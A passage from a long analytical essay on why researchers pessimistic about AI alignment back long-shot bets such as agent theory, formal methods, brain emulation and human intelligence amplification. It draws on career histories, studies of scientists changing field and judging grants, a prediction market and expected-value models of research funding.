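The rest of his list has little to do with his training. He wants AI companies to write better statements of principle for their models, and wants randomised trials of how AI agents affect the organisations that use them. He suggests that philosophers and religious groups draft amendments to the principles Anthropic has written for Claude, and thinks this may be the most effective thing they could do in 2026. If he were generalising from his own skills, he would tell them to support verification, but he gives different people different advice, as the skill account predicts.

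### Benson-Tilsen leaves mathematics

Benson-Tilsen describes his career as "former AGI alignment at MIRI, now human intelligence enhancement". The Doom Debates podcast episode *Former MIRI Researcher Solving AI Alignment by Engineering Smarter Human Babies* (2025) covers his move from MIRI to the Berkeley Genomics Project, which he founded with Rachel Reid. He moved because he no longer thought anyone alive could solve alignment.

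He made the move without a track record on similar projects, as he admits in *accelerating strong human germline genomic engineering to make lots of geniuses*, the Berkeley Genomics Project's appeal for donations from early 2025. By then he had spent three years teaching himself the subject and was living on what he calls his "meager personal savings". In *New cause area*, a post asking effective altruists to support reprogenetics, he writes that he isn't a trained biologist. He invites sceptics to name a geneticist or stem-cell biologist they would trust, and offers to pay that person to criticise his technical case. He has already had some experts check parts of it, but says he isn't fully satisfied with the result.

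Habit alone can't explain this. He left his area of expertise, with no salary to attract him, for a field where he had to ask specialists whether he was wrong. Motivated reasoning also doesn't easily explain the offer to pay critics, although he wouldn't have to believe them.

Benson-Tilsen has kept more of his old way of working than the change of subject suggests. He reads the scientific literature, looks for ways around obstacles, writes long technical reports, argues about ethics and introduces researchers to people who might fund them, but he doesn't grow stem cells. Reid runs the events, including the yearly summit, which drew more than 100 people in June 2025. A mathematician who has spent years on a problem with no settled methods may be quite good at drawing up a roadmap for a technology that doesn't exist yet. So Benson-Tilsen may have found a job in genetics that suits a theorist,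 which would fit the skill account as well as the belief account.

Deference may also have played a part. In 2022, three years before the appeal, Yudkowsky published an essay declaring that humanity wasn't going to solve alignment, and Benson-Tilsen admits that he partly defers to Yudkowsky on amplification. But if deference were the main cause, more of his MIRI colleagues should have gone into genetics, and most of the well-known ones did something else.

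Deference is easier to see among Benson-Tilsen's donors. Rafe Kennedy, who gave the project $7,000, wrote that he was "deferring fairly hard on the technical picture". Kennedy expected powerful AI sooner than Benson-Tilsen did, and worried that people slightly cleverer than John von Neumann might join the race to build it. He donated anyway, partly because Benson-Tilsen's writing had answered many of his other concerns.

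### MIRI gives up its own bet

MIRI had worked on agent theory for most of its history. In January 2024, it announced that it would prioritize policy and public communication over research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time without a halt. Later that year, it considered keeping its agent theorists as a semi-independent group but parted ways with them. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, now gives interviews, including one on the podcast Clearer Thinking, about subjects such as tracking computer chips and a possible agreement between the United States and China.

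When their beliefs changed, MIRI's leaders changed their plans and gave up the work that had made them known, even though the organisation had two decades behind it. That counts against sunk cost as an explanation for their choices. But they didn't have to learn a new trade, because a campaign for a halt needs someone who can persuade the public, and Yudkowsky had been writing to do that since long before 2024.

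One reader was puzzled that MIRI stopped supporting its theorists, because if the plan is to halt AI and then raise a generation of cleverer researchers, those researchers will want as much theory as possible to start from. MIRI's leaders could reply that a halt has to come first and that other donors can pay for theory. Abram Demski, one of the theorists who left, still works on agent theory. He and MIRI's leaders had heard the same arguments for years, and each side went on to the work it was best at, so skill explains the split more easily than belief does.

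### Seven other backers

The table adds seven people whose careers are well known. Six of them still count as pessimists. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Yudkowsky still fears there will be no time to learn from failures before superhuman AI arrives, while other researchers have become more hopeful. Anders Sandberg is the doubtful case. He wrote a well-known 2008 roadmap for emulation with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, but he studies many possible futures and hasn't committed to the view that ordinary alignment will fail. In the title of his talk at the 2023 workshop, listed in Foresight Institute's *2023 WBE Workshop Report*, he asked whether emulation might be "Too Little, Too Late".

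| Person | Training | First bet | Present bet | Stated reason | Pessimist now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliezer Yudkowsky | Self-taught, no degree | Agent theory | A halt, then amplification | Alignment is beyond today's researchers | Yes |
| Nate Soares | Computer science, software engineering | Agent theory | A halt, then amplification | The same | Yes |
| John Wentworth | Undergraduate degree, then data science | Agent theory | Agent theory | Most other alignment work avoids the hard problems | Yes |
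| Vanessa Kosoy | Mathematics, software engineering | Agent theory | Agent theory | Engineers need a mathematical account of what an aligned agent is | Yes |
| Steven Byrnes | Physics | Neuroscience of human motives (outside the four bets) | The same | Future AI may learn much as brains do, so people need to know what makes humans care about each other | Yes |
| Max Tegmark | Physics | Formal methods | Formal methods and a halt | Testing can't guarantee the safety of a system cleverer than its testers | Yes |
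| Anders Sandberg | Computational neuroscience | Emulation | Emulation, among many other subjects | An emulation would at least fail in familiar human ways | Not clearly |

Wentworth, Kosoy and Sandberg have stayed close to what they trained in or already did. All three explanations predict that many people will, so these careers are weak evidence for any one explanation.

Byrnes and Tegmark are more useful evidence because both trained in physics but chose different bets. Tegmark, a cosmologist, chose proofs, where a physicist's mathematics helps. Byrnes taught himself neuroscience, then argued against trying to emulate a brain before working out how it operates, so learning about brains didn't make him favour the bet that uses brain science most directly. Physicists evidently have a wide choice of bets, though their training may still have ruled some out, since neither man chose genetics.

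Yudkowsky and Soares are the clearest examples of people who recommend a field other than their own. They spent years on theory and now call amplification the most promising option, although neither is a biologist or would do the laboratory work. Someone who ranked the bets by their own skills wouldn't say this. Benson-Tilsen, a mathematician by background, came to much the same view, so three people with different educations share both a set of beliefs and a bet, as the belief account predicts. But all three worked at MIRI, so one of them could have persuaded the other two, instead of each reaching the conclusion separately from the same evidence.

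### How far a mover really moves

People who change fields still tend to choose among fields they know something about. By 2023 Dalrymple had studied the brain, used formal methods and attended MIRI's workshops on agent theory, which gave him some experience of three of the four bets, and he chose from those three. He has never worked on the fourth, genetic technology, though he told Alfour that using it to give parents more options would be good, provided nobody was forced to use it. His education could have limited which bets he considered, and his beliefs could then have decided which of those he chose.

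Benson-Tilsen's list was longer. He surveyed many ways of amplifying intelligence, including brain implants and drugs, and picked one that he had to learn from the beginning. His career is the strongest evidence for the belief account among these nine people. Prior expertise would matter much less than critics suspect if most backers were like him. If most were like Dalrymple, a donor could trust a backer's preference among the bets that backer knows, but should learn little from the backer never mentioning the others.

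Nine hand-picked people can't show which type is more common. If 200 people backed long-shot bets and only 5% of them ever left their field, there would still be ten movers, enough to fill the whole sample, and a writer looking for interesting careers would probably find them. Prominent backers are also unusual in other ways. Thiel and Google's co-founder Larry Page gave Dalrymple personal grants, which let him change subject without asking a university's permission. A postdoc with a family and a two-year contract might hold the same beliefs but stay in the same field.

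Backers also gave most of their reasons after making their decisions. In 2026, Dalrymple divided his past beliefs into neat periods, but people tend to remember their decisions as more orderly than they were. His forecast that Nemaload would be finished within three years is better evidence, because he made it before he knew the outcome. Backers can also say in advance what would make them change careers. One supporter of genetic enhancement wrote that they would probably switch to something else if they thought the odds of success were below 10%. If their estimate falls that far, anyone can check whether they switch.

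People who gave up are the hardest to find. Someone who tried agent theory for two years, got nowhere and went back to programming probably hasn't published an essay about it. If most such people left because they had stopped believing in the bet, that supports the belief account. If they still believed in it but couldn't make progress or find a salary, that supports the selection account. The teams of category theorists that Safeguarded AI released in 2025 would make a good test, because ARIA knows who they are. Those who joined out of concern about AI should now be looking for other safety work, while those who joined for the mathematics should be happy to go back to it.

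## What studies of scientists say about changing field and judging ideas

Economists and sociologists have studied, across science, how much researchers usually lose by changing field and how far a donor should trust specialists on their own subject. Nine careers are too few to answer either question. Most of the data in these studies come from biomedicine, where public funders keep records on thousands of applicants.

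### The pivot penalty

Hill and colleagues found in *The pivot penalty in research* (Nature, 2025) that the further researchers' new papers and patents departed from their earlier work, the less impact the new work had.

A penalty like this could arise because newcomers do worse work, or because nobody in the new field notices work that is equally good. Some scientists may also move because their old research has stopped producing results, and they might have done badly anyway. *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an outside review of the work under an earlier title, praises the data but raises other possible explanations, including the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer. The reviewer also wanted more on the benefits of pivoting.

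*The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) examines the penalty for changing field among applicants to doctoral programmes. Those who try to enter a new discipline are already at a disadvantage in admissions. They haven't yet built up the expertise, contacts and reputation that an established scientist gives up by moving, so those losses can't fully explain the penalty. A recommendation from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three-quarters of the disadvantage, though the evidence is only suggestive.

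The outsiders who enrolled were less likely to graduate than other students. If admissions committees had simply been prejudiced, and so demanded more of outsiders than of everyone else, the outsiders they admitted should have been unusually good. The committees' caution therefore seems to have had some basis, unless the departments went on treating the outsiders badly after admitting them.

The students who changed discipline had worse typical results, and they were also no more likely to produce exceptionally successful research. This matters because long-shot bets are worth taking only for their rare successes, so a pessimist might accept a worse typical result in return for a better chance of a breakthrough.

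### The price of moving a scientist

In *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), the Harvard economist Kyle Myers studied how much money it takes to get scientists to change subject. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest funder of biomedical research, lets most applicants propose almost anything they like. It also issues calls for work on particular subjects, with money set aside for the winners. Myers compared the text of 453 of these calls, issued from 2006 to 2009, with scientists' earlier publications. This let him estimate how much more money a call had to offer to get scientists to apply when its subject was less familiar to them.

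A bigger pot of money attracts more rivals, so scientists may not apply for it even if they care a great deal about money. Myers (2023) explains how he corrected for this in *The Economics of Science*, a set of lecture slides. He first estimated each scientist's chance of applying from the size of the pot and the familiarity of the subject. He then added up everyone else's chances to get the number of rivals a scientist should expect, and included that number in a second estimate. Without this step, scientists seem much less responsive to money than they are.

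Even with the correction, shifting a scientist's subject by one standard deviation took a fourfold rise in expected funding (the size of a grant multiplied by the chance of winning it). An early draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the required rise at $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a very small change of research topic. In the paper's online appendix, Myers imagines a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in rhesus monkeys would be a close next project. Testing a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV, also in rhesus monkeys, would be about one standard deviation further away. The two projects would look nearly the same to most outsiders, but the scientist would want four times the expected funding to find the DNA vaccine project as attractive as the dengue project.

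*Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being among the 1% of scientists whose past work best matches a funding call has roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile. A donor who wants stem-cell research done for reprogenetics should therefore look first for the few biologists who are almost doing it already. At $1 million a year each, a donor with $10 million could redirect only two scientists for five years, and only to work close to what they already do.

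The price doesn't explain why scientists are so reluctant. Myers notes that one piece of laboratory equipment often costs more than $100,000, and that specialised knowledge limits which ideas people can pursue. He also mentions scientists' preferences about the nature of their work. His estimate combines all of these, so it is consistent both with people sensibly using their skills and with their being attached to familiar tools. Part of the price may also be for working on unattractive subjects rather than unfamiliar ones. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these calls to fill gaps where the agency has no active grants, and scientists may have left some of those gaps because the subjects didn't appeal to them.

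Scientists who moved tended to stay with the new subject. Their targeted grants also led to at least as many publications as ordinary grants, perhaps because more productive scientists sought them. This result is more encouraging than the pivot penalty, but the moves were small, the scientists volunteered for them, and publication counts are a poor measure of quality. Still, even if it takes a lot of money to persuade scientists to move, their output need not fall much afterwards.

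Reluctance to change fields can be useful. Myers's slides describe a model by the economist Daron Acemoglu in which scientists divide their time between a technology that sells now and one that may sell later. They neglect the second because a rival may improve on their work before anyone wants to buy it, and the rival would then collect the reward. Society benefits no matter who gets the reward, so it would be better off with more work on the second technology. Myers points out that people who are stuck in a field, or who just like it, counteract this neglect. A theorist who stays in agent theory because she can't imagine doing anything else might be valuable for this reason, if agent theory turns out to matter.

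### Risky topics

Scientists can also take risks without leaving their field. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2015), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists’ Research Strategies*, built networks of chemical knowledge from the abstracts of research papers. A paper can add a new chemical or a new relationship between chemicals to these networks, or add detail to what is already known. It can also connect separate clusters of knowledge or strengthen existing ones.

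Foster and colleagues found that high-risk strategies were rare and that the mix of strategies hardly changed over time. Risky papers were more likely to have a large impact than conservative ones, but the researchers concluded that, on average, the possible rewards don't make up for the risk. Winners of major scientific prizes had taken more of these risks than other scientists, which suggests that some people take them in the hope of doing something extraordinary. This is weak evidence that taking such risks is a good plan, because people whose risks failed don't win prizes.

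The payoff in this calculation is the researcher's scientific reward. A gamble that is bad for a career can still be good for the world, so a pessimist who doesn't care about citations could reasonably take risks that most scientists avoid. Daniele Fanelli, who studies research practices at Stanford, told Inside Science in a comment on work by Evans's team that observational data alone don't establish whether scientists play safe because of how institutions reward them or because caution is a rational choice.

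Foster and colleagues' results don't necessarily conflict with those for doctoral students, who gained no extra chance of exceptional success by changing discipline. The chemists who tried something new were mostly still working in chemistry, whereas the students who changed discipline were new to their field whether or not their research was original. Both results would make sense if breakthroughs tend to come from people who try unfamiliar ideas in a field they know well. If so, an agent theorist with a strange new approach would have a better chance of a breakthrough than one who retrains as a neuroscientist.

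### Specialists as judges of their own field

Donors have to judge research bets as well as find people to work on them, and specialists are the obvious judges. In *Expertise versus Bias in Evaluation*, Li (2017) tested whether specialists on NIH review panels know more about projects in their own area, favour them, or both.

Li's 2013 draft, *Expertise vs. Bias in Evaluation*, describes the method. Li collected almost 100,000 grant applications and counted a reviewer as close to an applicant if the reviewer had cited the applicant's work in the previous five years. Good scientists get more citations, so simply comparing cited applicants with uncited ones would have confused favouritism with merit. Li instead compared applicants cited by the same number of panel members but by different numbers of permanent members. Permanent members have similar qualifications to temporary ones but more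 influence on the panel.

To measure quality, Li needed to know how the rejected projects would have turned out. Applicants for large NIH grants have often nearly finished the research they propose, and they tend to publish it even if the NIH rejects their application. Li matched applications to papers that came out too soon for the grant to have paid for them, then counted those papers' citations.

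In the draft, each extra permanent member who was close to an applicant raised the applicant's chance of funding by 3.1%, about as much as improving the application's quality by a quarter of a standard deviation. So reviewers favoured their own area, but they were also much better at telling good work from bad within it. If panels had treated these applicants like strangers, the quality of NIH-funded research would have fallen by 2–3%. The American Economic Association's *How can we make sure the best medical science gets funded?* (2017) gives about 3% for the published version, in which Li concludes that the benefits of expertise "weakly dominate" the costs of bias.

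Li's draft also has a simple model of how much bias a decision-maker should tolerate, which applies equally well to donors. Suppose a project's quality could be anything from 0 to 10 with equal probability, and the donor could instead spend the money elsewhere for a sure value of 6. An expert can see the project's quality, but gets a private benefit *B* if her field receives the money. She therefore recommends any project with a quality above 6 − *B*. With these invented figures, the donor does as follows:

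| Expert's bias *B* | Worst project she recommends | Average quality of projects she recommends | Donor's average result from following her advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 7 | 6.6 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 6.0 |
| 6 | 0 | 5 | 5.0 |

A donor who ignores the expert always gets 6. A moderate bias does the donor little harm, because the expert still rejects the worst projects. If the bias is above 4, the donor should ignore the expert, and then even the best projects in the expert's field get no funding. Experts who praise everything in their own field can therefore harm it.

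Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, found that specialists were harsher on work close to their own. They ran a real competition for research ideas on hormone-related diseases at a US medical school, which attracted 150 proposals. Each of 142 researchers scored the likely impact of 15 randomly chosen proposals from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written them or who else was scoring them. Boudreau and colleagues measured how close a researcher was to a proposal by comparing its subject keywords with those of the researcher's publications.

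Evaluators whose expertise was closest to a proposal scored it about one point lower than the most distant evaluators did. If only the closest experts had ranked the proposals, the average proposal would have moved by about 32 places out of 150. Boudreau and colleagues think specialists notice more, and that most of what they notice is problems because a proposal's benefits are easier for everyone to see.

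The experiment found little sign of self-interest among evaluators. If they had wanted to hold back competitors, they should have been especially hard on new ideas in their own speciality, but they weren't. Senior and junior evaluators also behaved alike. The experiment's main limit is that nobody knows how good the proposals were, so the specialists could have been more accurate than the other evaluators or just too severe.

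These results conflict with Li's, and Boudreau and colleagues suggest some reasons. NIH reviewers know who the applicants are and discuss them in a meeting, while the evaluators in the experiment worked alone and didn't know whose proposals they were reading. The two studies also define closeness differently. A reviewer who has cited an applicant has presumably found that person's work useful, but a researcher who shares keywords with a proposal may think its approach is wrong. Specialists could easily be generous to colleagues they respect while still being hard on anonymous ideas in the same field.

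Pessimists mostly know each other, so Li's panels are probably the better guide to how they treat one another's projects. But if specialists see the flaws in their own field and miss those in others, as the experiment suggests, a researcher may leave a bet she understands for one that looks better only because she knows less about it. Benson-Tilsen, Yudkowsky and Soares all turned from theory to a biological bet. Their careers seemed to support the belief account, but they may have come to believe in amplification partly because they saw its problems less clearly. Benson-Tilsen's offer to pay biologists to criticise his plans is a sensible precaution against this.

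### Optimism without bias

People who choose a subject may overrate it even if they reason honestly. *The Quality of Expertise* argues that people who decide to research a question must believe the research will be fruitful, so those who study it will be optimists on average.

For example, suppose that agent theory has a 2% chance of success. Of 300 people who consider working on it, 100 put the chance at 1%, 100 at 2% and 100 at 3%, so their average estimate is right. If only those who say 3% take up the work, every agent theorist will overestimate its chances by half, though none of them has engaged in motivated reasoning. A donor who later surveys the field will find that everyone in it says 3%.

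The same thing would happen with the other three bets. This is one innocent explanation of why the backers of each bet think theirs is best. Surveying people who considered a bet and turned it down, as well as those who chose it, would correct for this.

This optimism is compatible with the harsh evaluations that Boudreau and colleagues found. A geneticist might be too hopeful about reprogenetics as a whole and still harshly criticize a proposal for editing stem cells. In that case, a donor should give more weight to the geneticist's ranking of projects within reprogenetics than to her view of how reprogenetics compares with emulation.

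### New ideas and their judges

Boudreau and colleagues also measured each proposal's novelty as the share of its keyword pairs that had never appeared together in the medical literature. A little novelty raised a proposal's score, but the most novel fifth of proposals scored worse. This held after they allowed for differences in subject, length and the author's record. But they couldn't assign novelty at random, so very new ideas may really have been worse on average.

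If evaluators do undervalue new ideas, that may partly explain the pivot penalty. Someone who moves from physics to neuroscience is likely to combine ideas that neuroscientists haven't seen together, and they may cite her less than she deserves. Even if her work is good, the move could still hurt her career, because she would need neuroscientists to hire her and fund her experiments.

This bias would also be a problem for researchers seeking ordinary grants for long-shot bets. Asking more reviewers wouldn't help, since averaging reduces random errors but not a bias they all share. Boudreau and colleagues suggest warning evaluators about the problem and showing them a measure of each proposal's novelty. A donor could also set money aside for unusual ideas, as the NIH does with some of its calls. One reason for these calls, according to a former director of an NIH institute, is that high-risk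 science may suffer in normal peer review.

### From medical research to long-shot bets

The studies apply best to the two biological bets. Reprogenetics needs people like those the NIH funds, who have laboratories, equipment and careers that depend on publications. For an established biologist, the cost of moving should be at least as high as Myers found, unless she cares enough about the danger from AI to accept worse terms. A mathematician working on agent theory has no laboratory to replace, so some moves should cost her less.

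The penalty for being a newcomer should be smaller in agent theory and parts of reprogenetics, where everyone is partly a beginner, but the lack of experts makes judging harder. An NIH panel usually has 15 to 30 permanent members and 10 to 20 temporary ones, whereas in agent theory the few people who know a line of work well enough to judge it are likely to be the applicant's friends, rivals or employers. Donors can use experts from neighbouring subjects, such as mathematicians who have no interest in AI, but they can judge only whether the mathematics is good.

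Li's favourable conclusion about experts also depends on their having real information. NIH reviewers could predict, to some extent, which projects would earn citations, but nobody has shown that agent theorists or geneticists can predict which projects will reduce the chance of catastrophe. Suppose the expert in the donor example can't tell good projects from bad ones. She should then expect every project to have a quality of 5, and with a bias of just over 1 she would recommend all of them. Expert advice about long-shot bets could therefore be worthless even if the experts' bias is no larger than one that does little harm in medicine.

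Citations and grants are also poor substitutes for safety because they measure what other scientists want, and most scientists don't want a theory of aligned agents or a genome chosen for intelligence. Changing field could halve someone's citations and still be right if the new bet were many times better than the old one. The studies help estimate what a pessimist loses by changing field, but not how much better one bet is than another.

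These studies give a baseline for comparing the people in the career histories. NIH scientists typically wanted four times the expected funding to move from working on one monkey vaccine to another. Benson-Tilsen's move from mathematics to reprogenetics was far larger, and there was no salary to attract him, so strong beliefs about the problem are a much more likely cause than ordinary career incentives.

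Changing field may also be getting easier. Myers's data end in 2009, long before a mathematician could ask an AI system to explain stem-cell biology or check her plan for an experiment. If such help makes learning a new field much quicker, more pessimists should be willing to change bets, and those who still refuse will find it harder to give their training as the reason.

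## Attempts to compare the bets on one scale

Several people have tried to quantify how much better one bet is than another. None of the attempts below estimates how much each of the four bets would lower the chance of catastrophe. The most useful ones compare two of the bets, and others produce a figure that looks like expected value but measures something else. A donor may have made a fuller comparison without publishing it.

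### A market in reasons for success

Yudkowsky runs a question on Manifold, a website where people bet play money on future events. In *If Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, traders bet on which of about 15 explanations will be the reason if artificial general intelligence (AI as capable as people in all areas) turns out well. The price of each explanation is roughly the probability traders give it, assuming the outcome is okay.

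Two of the stories involve long-shot bets. In one, the world stops the creation of powerful AI for long enough to develop "human intelligence augmentation, uploading, or some other pathway" out of danger. In the other, somebody finds a new kind of AI that is much easier to align, and it matures fast enough to beat today's neural networks. In February 2026, after 593 people had traded, traders gave the first a 3% chance and the second 6%. The favourite, at 19%, was that a simple method works, such as training a model on human data and rewarding it for being nice.

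These prices change a lot. The last column shows a third scenario, in which an unaligned AI happens to want a universe full of happy beings and leaves people alone.

| Date | Traders | Halt, then enhancement or uploading | New, more alignable AI | Unaligned AI happens to want something good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 553 | 5% | 12% | 1% |
| Summer 2025 | 559 | 7% | 9% | 3% |
| September 2025 | 578 | 1.7% | 14% | 1.9% |
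| December 2025 | 585 | 1.3% | 5% | 33% |
| February 2026 | 593 | 3% | 6% | 1.3% |

A few determined traders explain the third story's 17-fold rise in probability in late 2025, and its fall back by February, better than new information does. One user calculated that three units of play money, out of a pool of about 150,000, would move an answer from 0% to 10%. Another, Krantz, believes so strongly in a new kind of intelligence that the matching option once reached 80%. Krantz wrote that the main aim of these bets was to "convey information to intelligent people that have an influence over research", a form of advertising that would have been more expensive with real money.

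Yudkowsky himself warns that people judge a possibility more likely when somebody splits it into many parts. He had listed 15 ways to succeed and no ways to fail. One option is a joke about this, that reality is very impressed by long lists of good outcomes. In September 2025 the joke stood at 3%, higher than a worldwide halt followed by enhancement or uploading.

The question is only about worlds where things go well, so traders can ignore the others and bet on which story is likeliest in those worlds. This weakens another of their complaints, that nobody can collect winnings if everyone is dead. The long wait is a bigger problem. Someone who thinks the 3% option deserves 1% can stake 97 units to win 3, a profit of about 3% that may take decades to arrive. One trader advised another to sell and put the money into questions that would resolve sooner. Small mistakes in the price of unlikely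 options can therefore last for years.

The market's prices are shares of the good outcomes, so even perfect prices would not be expected values. A reader has to multiply the 3% by the chance of a good outcome to get the overall chance that a halt and enhancement will save the world. An optimist who gives AI a 50% chance of turning out okay, and attributes 3% of that chance to the halt, puts the overall chance at 1.5%. A pessimist who gives AI a 5% chance of turning out okay might attribute 20% of it to the halt, because he has ruled out the easier ways to reach a good outcome. His overall figure is 1%. He would price the halt much higher than the optimist would in this market, although he thinks it is less likely to save the world.

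The 1.5% overstates the bet's expected value, because in some of those futures another plan would have worked if this one hadn't been available. If that were true in a third of them, the bet would lower the chance of catastrophe by only 1 percentage point. A donor would then have to work out how much of that point one more dollar buys. If simple training just works, as in the favourite story, it will probably work without the donor's help, so the most likely route to success could have almost no marginal value.

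A commenter called Jennifer ran into this difficulty in *Arguably the most important topic*, a discussion of the market, when she sorted the options by what each would imply for someone deciding what to do. By her count, traders had put 74% of the probability on stories that mostly needed luck. But she ended up doubting that the sorting was useful, because a good outcome might be very unlikely for any reason and might need several strange efforts at once. In that case, she argued, people should work on making the good outcome happen, whatever its most likely cause.

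Most of Manifold's traders don't seem to be pessimists. In February 2026 they gave a combined 55% to four stories in which ordinary alignment work succeeds, AI does the alignment work, or AI arrives slowly enough for people to learn as they go. A pessimist who ruled out all four and scaled up the rest in proportion would give about 7% to the halt and 13% to the new kind of AI.

The options don't match the four bets, however. Amplification and emulation share one option with a global halt, so we can't tell from its price which of them traders prefer. Agent theory might lead to the new kind of AI described in one option, but so might other research, and it could equally help in another, where people solve alignment the hard way during a long delay. Formal methods have no option of their own. The only figure for amplification without much of a slowdown comes from a duplicate of the market *If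 Artificial General Intelligence has an okay outcome*, in which 13 people had traded. There, a crash programme to create cleverer people in time stood at 1.1%, and the version with a halt at 6%. Thirteen traders are too few to learn much from, but their prices fit the view that amplification needs a halt first.

The definition of "okay" also narrows the question. An outcome counts only if people alive today are unharmed and the future reaches at least 20% of its greatest possible value. If humanity survived but kept only one galaxy while AI took the rest, the outcome would not count. One reader objected that someone who survives Russian roulette while holding a losing lottery ticket has had an okay outcome. A pessimist who mainly wants people to survive might favor quite different explanations of how an okay outcome came about.

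### Made-up numbers for amplification

Benson-Tilsen's *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* opens with a table of what he repeatedly stresses are "made-up numbers". He counts emulation as one of the methods, so the essay compares two of the four bets.

Invented numbers can still be useful. A forecaster who guesses 5% when the truth is 20% gives readers more information than one who offers no figure, and readers can dispute the guess. One reader, for example, argued that emulation was closer than the table suggested.

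The essay's other figures measure ability, engineering and cost, which are hard to put in a common unit, so a donor can't add them up. Benson-Tilsen thinks that editing genes in an adult's brain could add two or three standard deviations of intelligence at most. Wiring distant parts of a brain together would probably take over a million connections to have much effect, and current implants provide fewer than 10,000. One method of breeding cells in a dish might supply more than ten standard deviations of genetic selection in a few months for very roughly $100,000, if someone first works out how to make the cells undergo the kind of division that produces eggs and sperm.

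Converting everything into standard deviations of intelligence wouldn't be enough, because the value of each method depends on what the cleverer people go on to do. If only people seven standard deviations above the mean can solve alignment, a method that reliably adds two may be worth much less than two-sevenths as much as one that adds seven. It might be worth nothing for this purpose, or a good deal if the people it helped could develop the better method.

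### What a few years are worth

Benson-Tilsen comes closer to an expected-value calculation on his blog. Writing as tsvibt, in *The benefit of intervening sooner*, he asks how much risk the world avoids if a plan that would prevent catastrophe begins some years earlier. He estimates that each year gained reduces the risk by between a third and a half of a percentage point.

The full answer is a formula. Suppose that the plan could begin in year *s*₁ or in the later year *s*₂. Then

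benefit = ∫ *f*(*t*) × [*F*(*t* + *s*₂) − *F*(*t* + *s*₁)] d*t*

Here *f*(*t*) is the probability density for the plan taking *t* years, and *F*(*y*) is the chance that AI has ruined the world by year *y*. The part in square brackets is the chance that ruin arrives after the plan would have finished if started early, but before it would have finished if started late. Starting early matters only in those cases. The integral averages this chance over how long the plan might take.

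If there were a 1% chance of ruin in each of the next 100 years, starting five years sooner would be worth about 5 percentage points, multiplied by the chance that the plan takes less than a century.

Benson-Tilsen's main example is amplification, with a steeper risk of 5% a year. For 20 years after someone develops the method, the amplified people are too young to solve anything. They then have to complete ten stages of research in sequence, each taking two years on average, so the plan needs about 40 years. At 5% a year, the world has roughly a 13.5% chance of lasting that long, allowing for variation in the speed of the research.

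The world also has to last until the method exists. If the method arrives in 5 years, the chance of surviving until then is 77%, and the plan has a 10.4% chance of finishing in time (0.77 × 13.5%). If it arrives in 10 years, the chance of surviving is 60%, and the plan's chance falls to 8.1%. Getting the method in 5 years instead of 10 therefore adds about 2.3 percentage points. Benson-Tilsen also calculates that, compared with getting it in 15 years, getting it in 10 adds 1.8 points and getting it in 5 adds 4.2.

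The answer depends heavily on the yearly risk. Benson-Tilsen uses 5% and, for comparison, 3%. The last two rows of this table apply his model to shorter timelines:

| Yearly risk of ruin | Median time until ruin | Plan finishes in time if the method arrives in 5 years | If it arrives in 10 years | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 23 years | 25.9% | 22.2% | 3.7 |
| 5% | 14 years | 10.4% | 8.1% | 2.3 |
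| 10% | 7 years | 1.1% | 0.6% | 0.4 |
| 20% | 3 years | 0.01% | 0.003% | less than 0.01 |

Someone who is sure that the risk is 20% a year should rule out amplification unless there is a halt, but someone who only thinks this is likely should not. Suppose she gives an 80% chance to a yearly risk of 20%, and a 20% chance to a yearly risk of 3%. Her expected gain is about 0.7 points, nearly all of it from the 3% case. If she had first averaged the two risks to about 17% a year, she would have calculated a gain of only 0.03 points. The bet can therefore be worthwhile even if the median timeline is short, but not if a short timeline is certain, which is why Benson-Tilsen argues so much about whether confidence in short timelines is justified.

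The model also assumes that ruin is certain without the plan, and that the amplified people always succeed if they have enough time. Benson-Tilsen says readers should scale the results down to allow for other possibilities. If amplified people have a 50% chance of ever solving alignment, and the chance of ruin without them is 80%, the 2.3 points become 0.9.

The formula also treats the plan and the arrival of dangerous AI as independent, an assumption that is harder to correct. It therefore leaves out the possibility that amplified people would speed up AI research, a worry Benson-Tilsen discussed in a later essay. If they did, the gain could be negative, which no scaling factor between zero and one would show.

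In *New cause area*, he gives a more cautious figure. Even if the median date for superhuman AI is less than 15 years away, he thinks having a way out in 40 years instead of 50 would lower the risk by "a percentage point or something". At a constant risk of 5% a year, having it ten years sooner would lower the risk by about 5 points, so he seems to have allowed for many things going wrong. He doesn't show his working, and he calls some of the assumptions behind the earlier post "rather questionable".

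These are estimates of how much a change in effort would reduce the risk, which the market doesn't provide. But they give the value of getting the method a year sooner, not the value of a dollar. A donor would also have to know how much sooner her money would bring the method, and Benson-Tilsen grants that some readers will doubt that anyone can speed it up by five or ten years. The formula could also be used for a theory of agents or a human emulation, with different guesses about how long the plan takes, but Benson-Tilsen works it through only for amplification. His result is a reason to speed up amplification, but it doesn't explain why he preferred it to the agent theory he had been doing at MIRI.

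### Grant-makers who state marginal values

Donors have to compare projects because money that goes to one can't go to another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) describes a system built around the right quantity, the value of an additional dollar. Twelve evaluators, called recommenders, advised Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds much AI safety work. For each applicant, a recommender drew a curve showing how the value of the next dollar depended on how much the applicant had already received. Tallinn drew similar curves for how much he wanted to rely on each recommender. Software then simulated many ways of dividing the money, and Tallinn could adjust the results.

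Suppose a recommender's curve for an agent-theory group starts at 10 units of value for the first dollar and falls steadily to zero at $500,000. Her curve for a reprogenetics company starts at 6 units and falls steadily to zero at $600,000. If she has $500,000 to give, the first $200,000 should all go to theory, because each of those dollars does more good there. She should then split the remaining $300,000 so that the next dollar to each is worth the same. Theory ends up with $300,000 and reprogenetics with $200,000, and the last dollar to each is worth 4 units.

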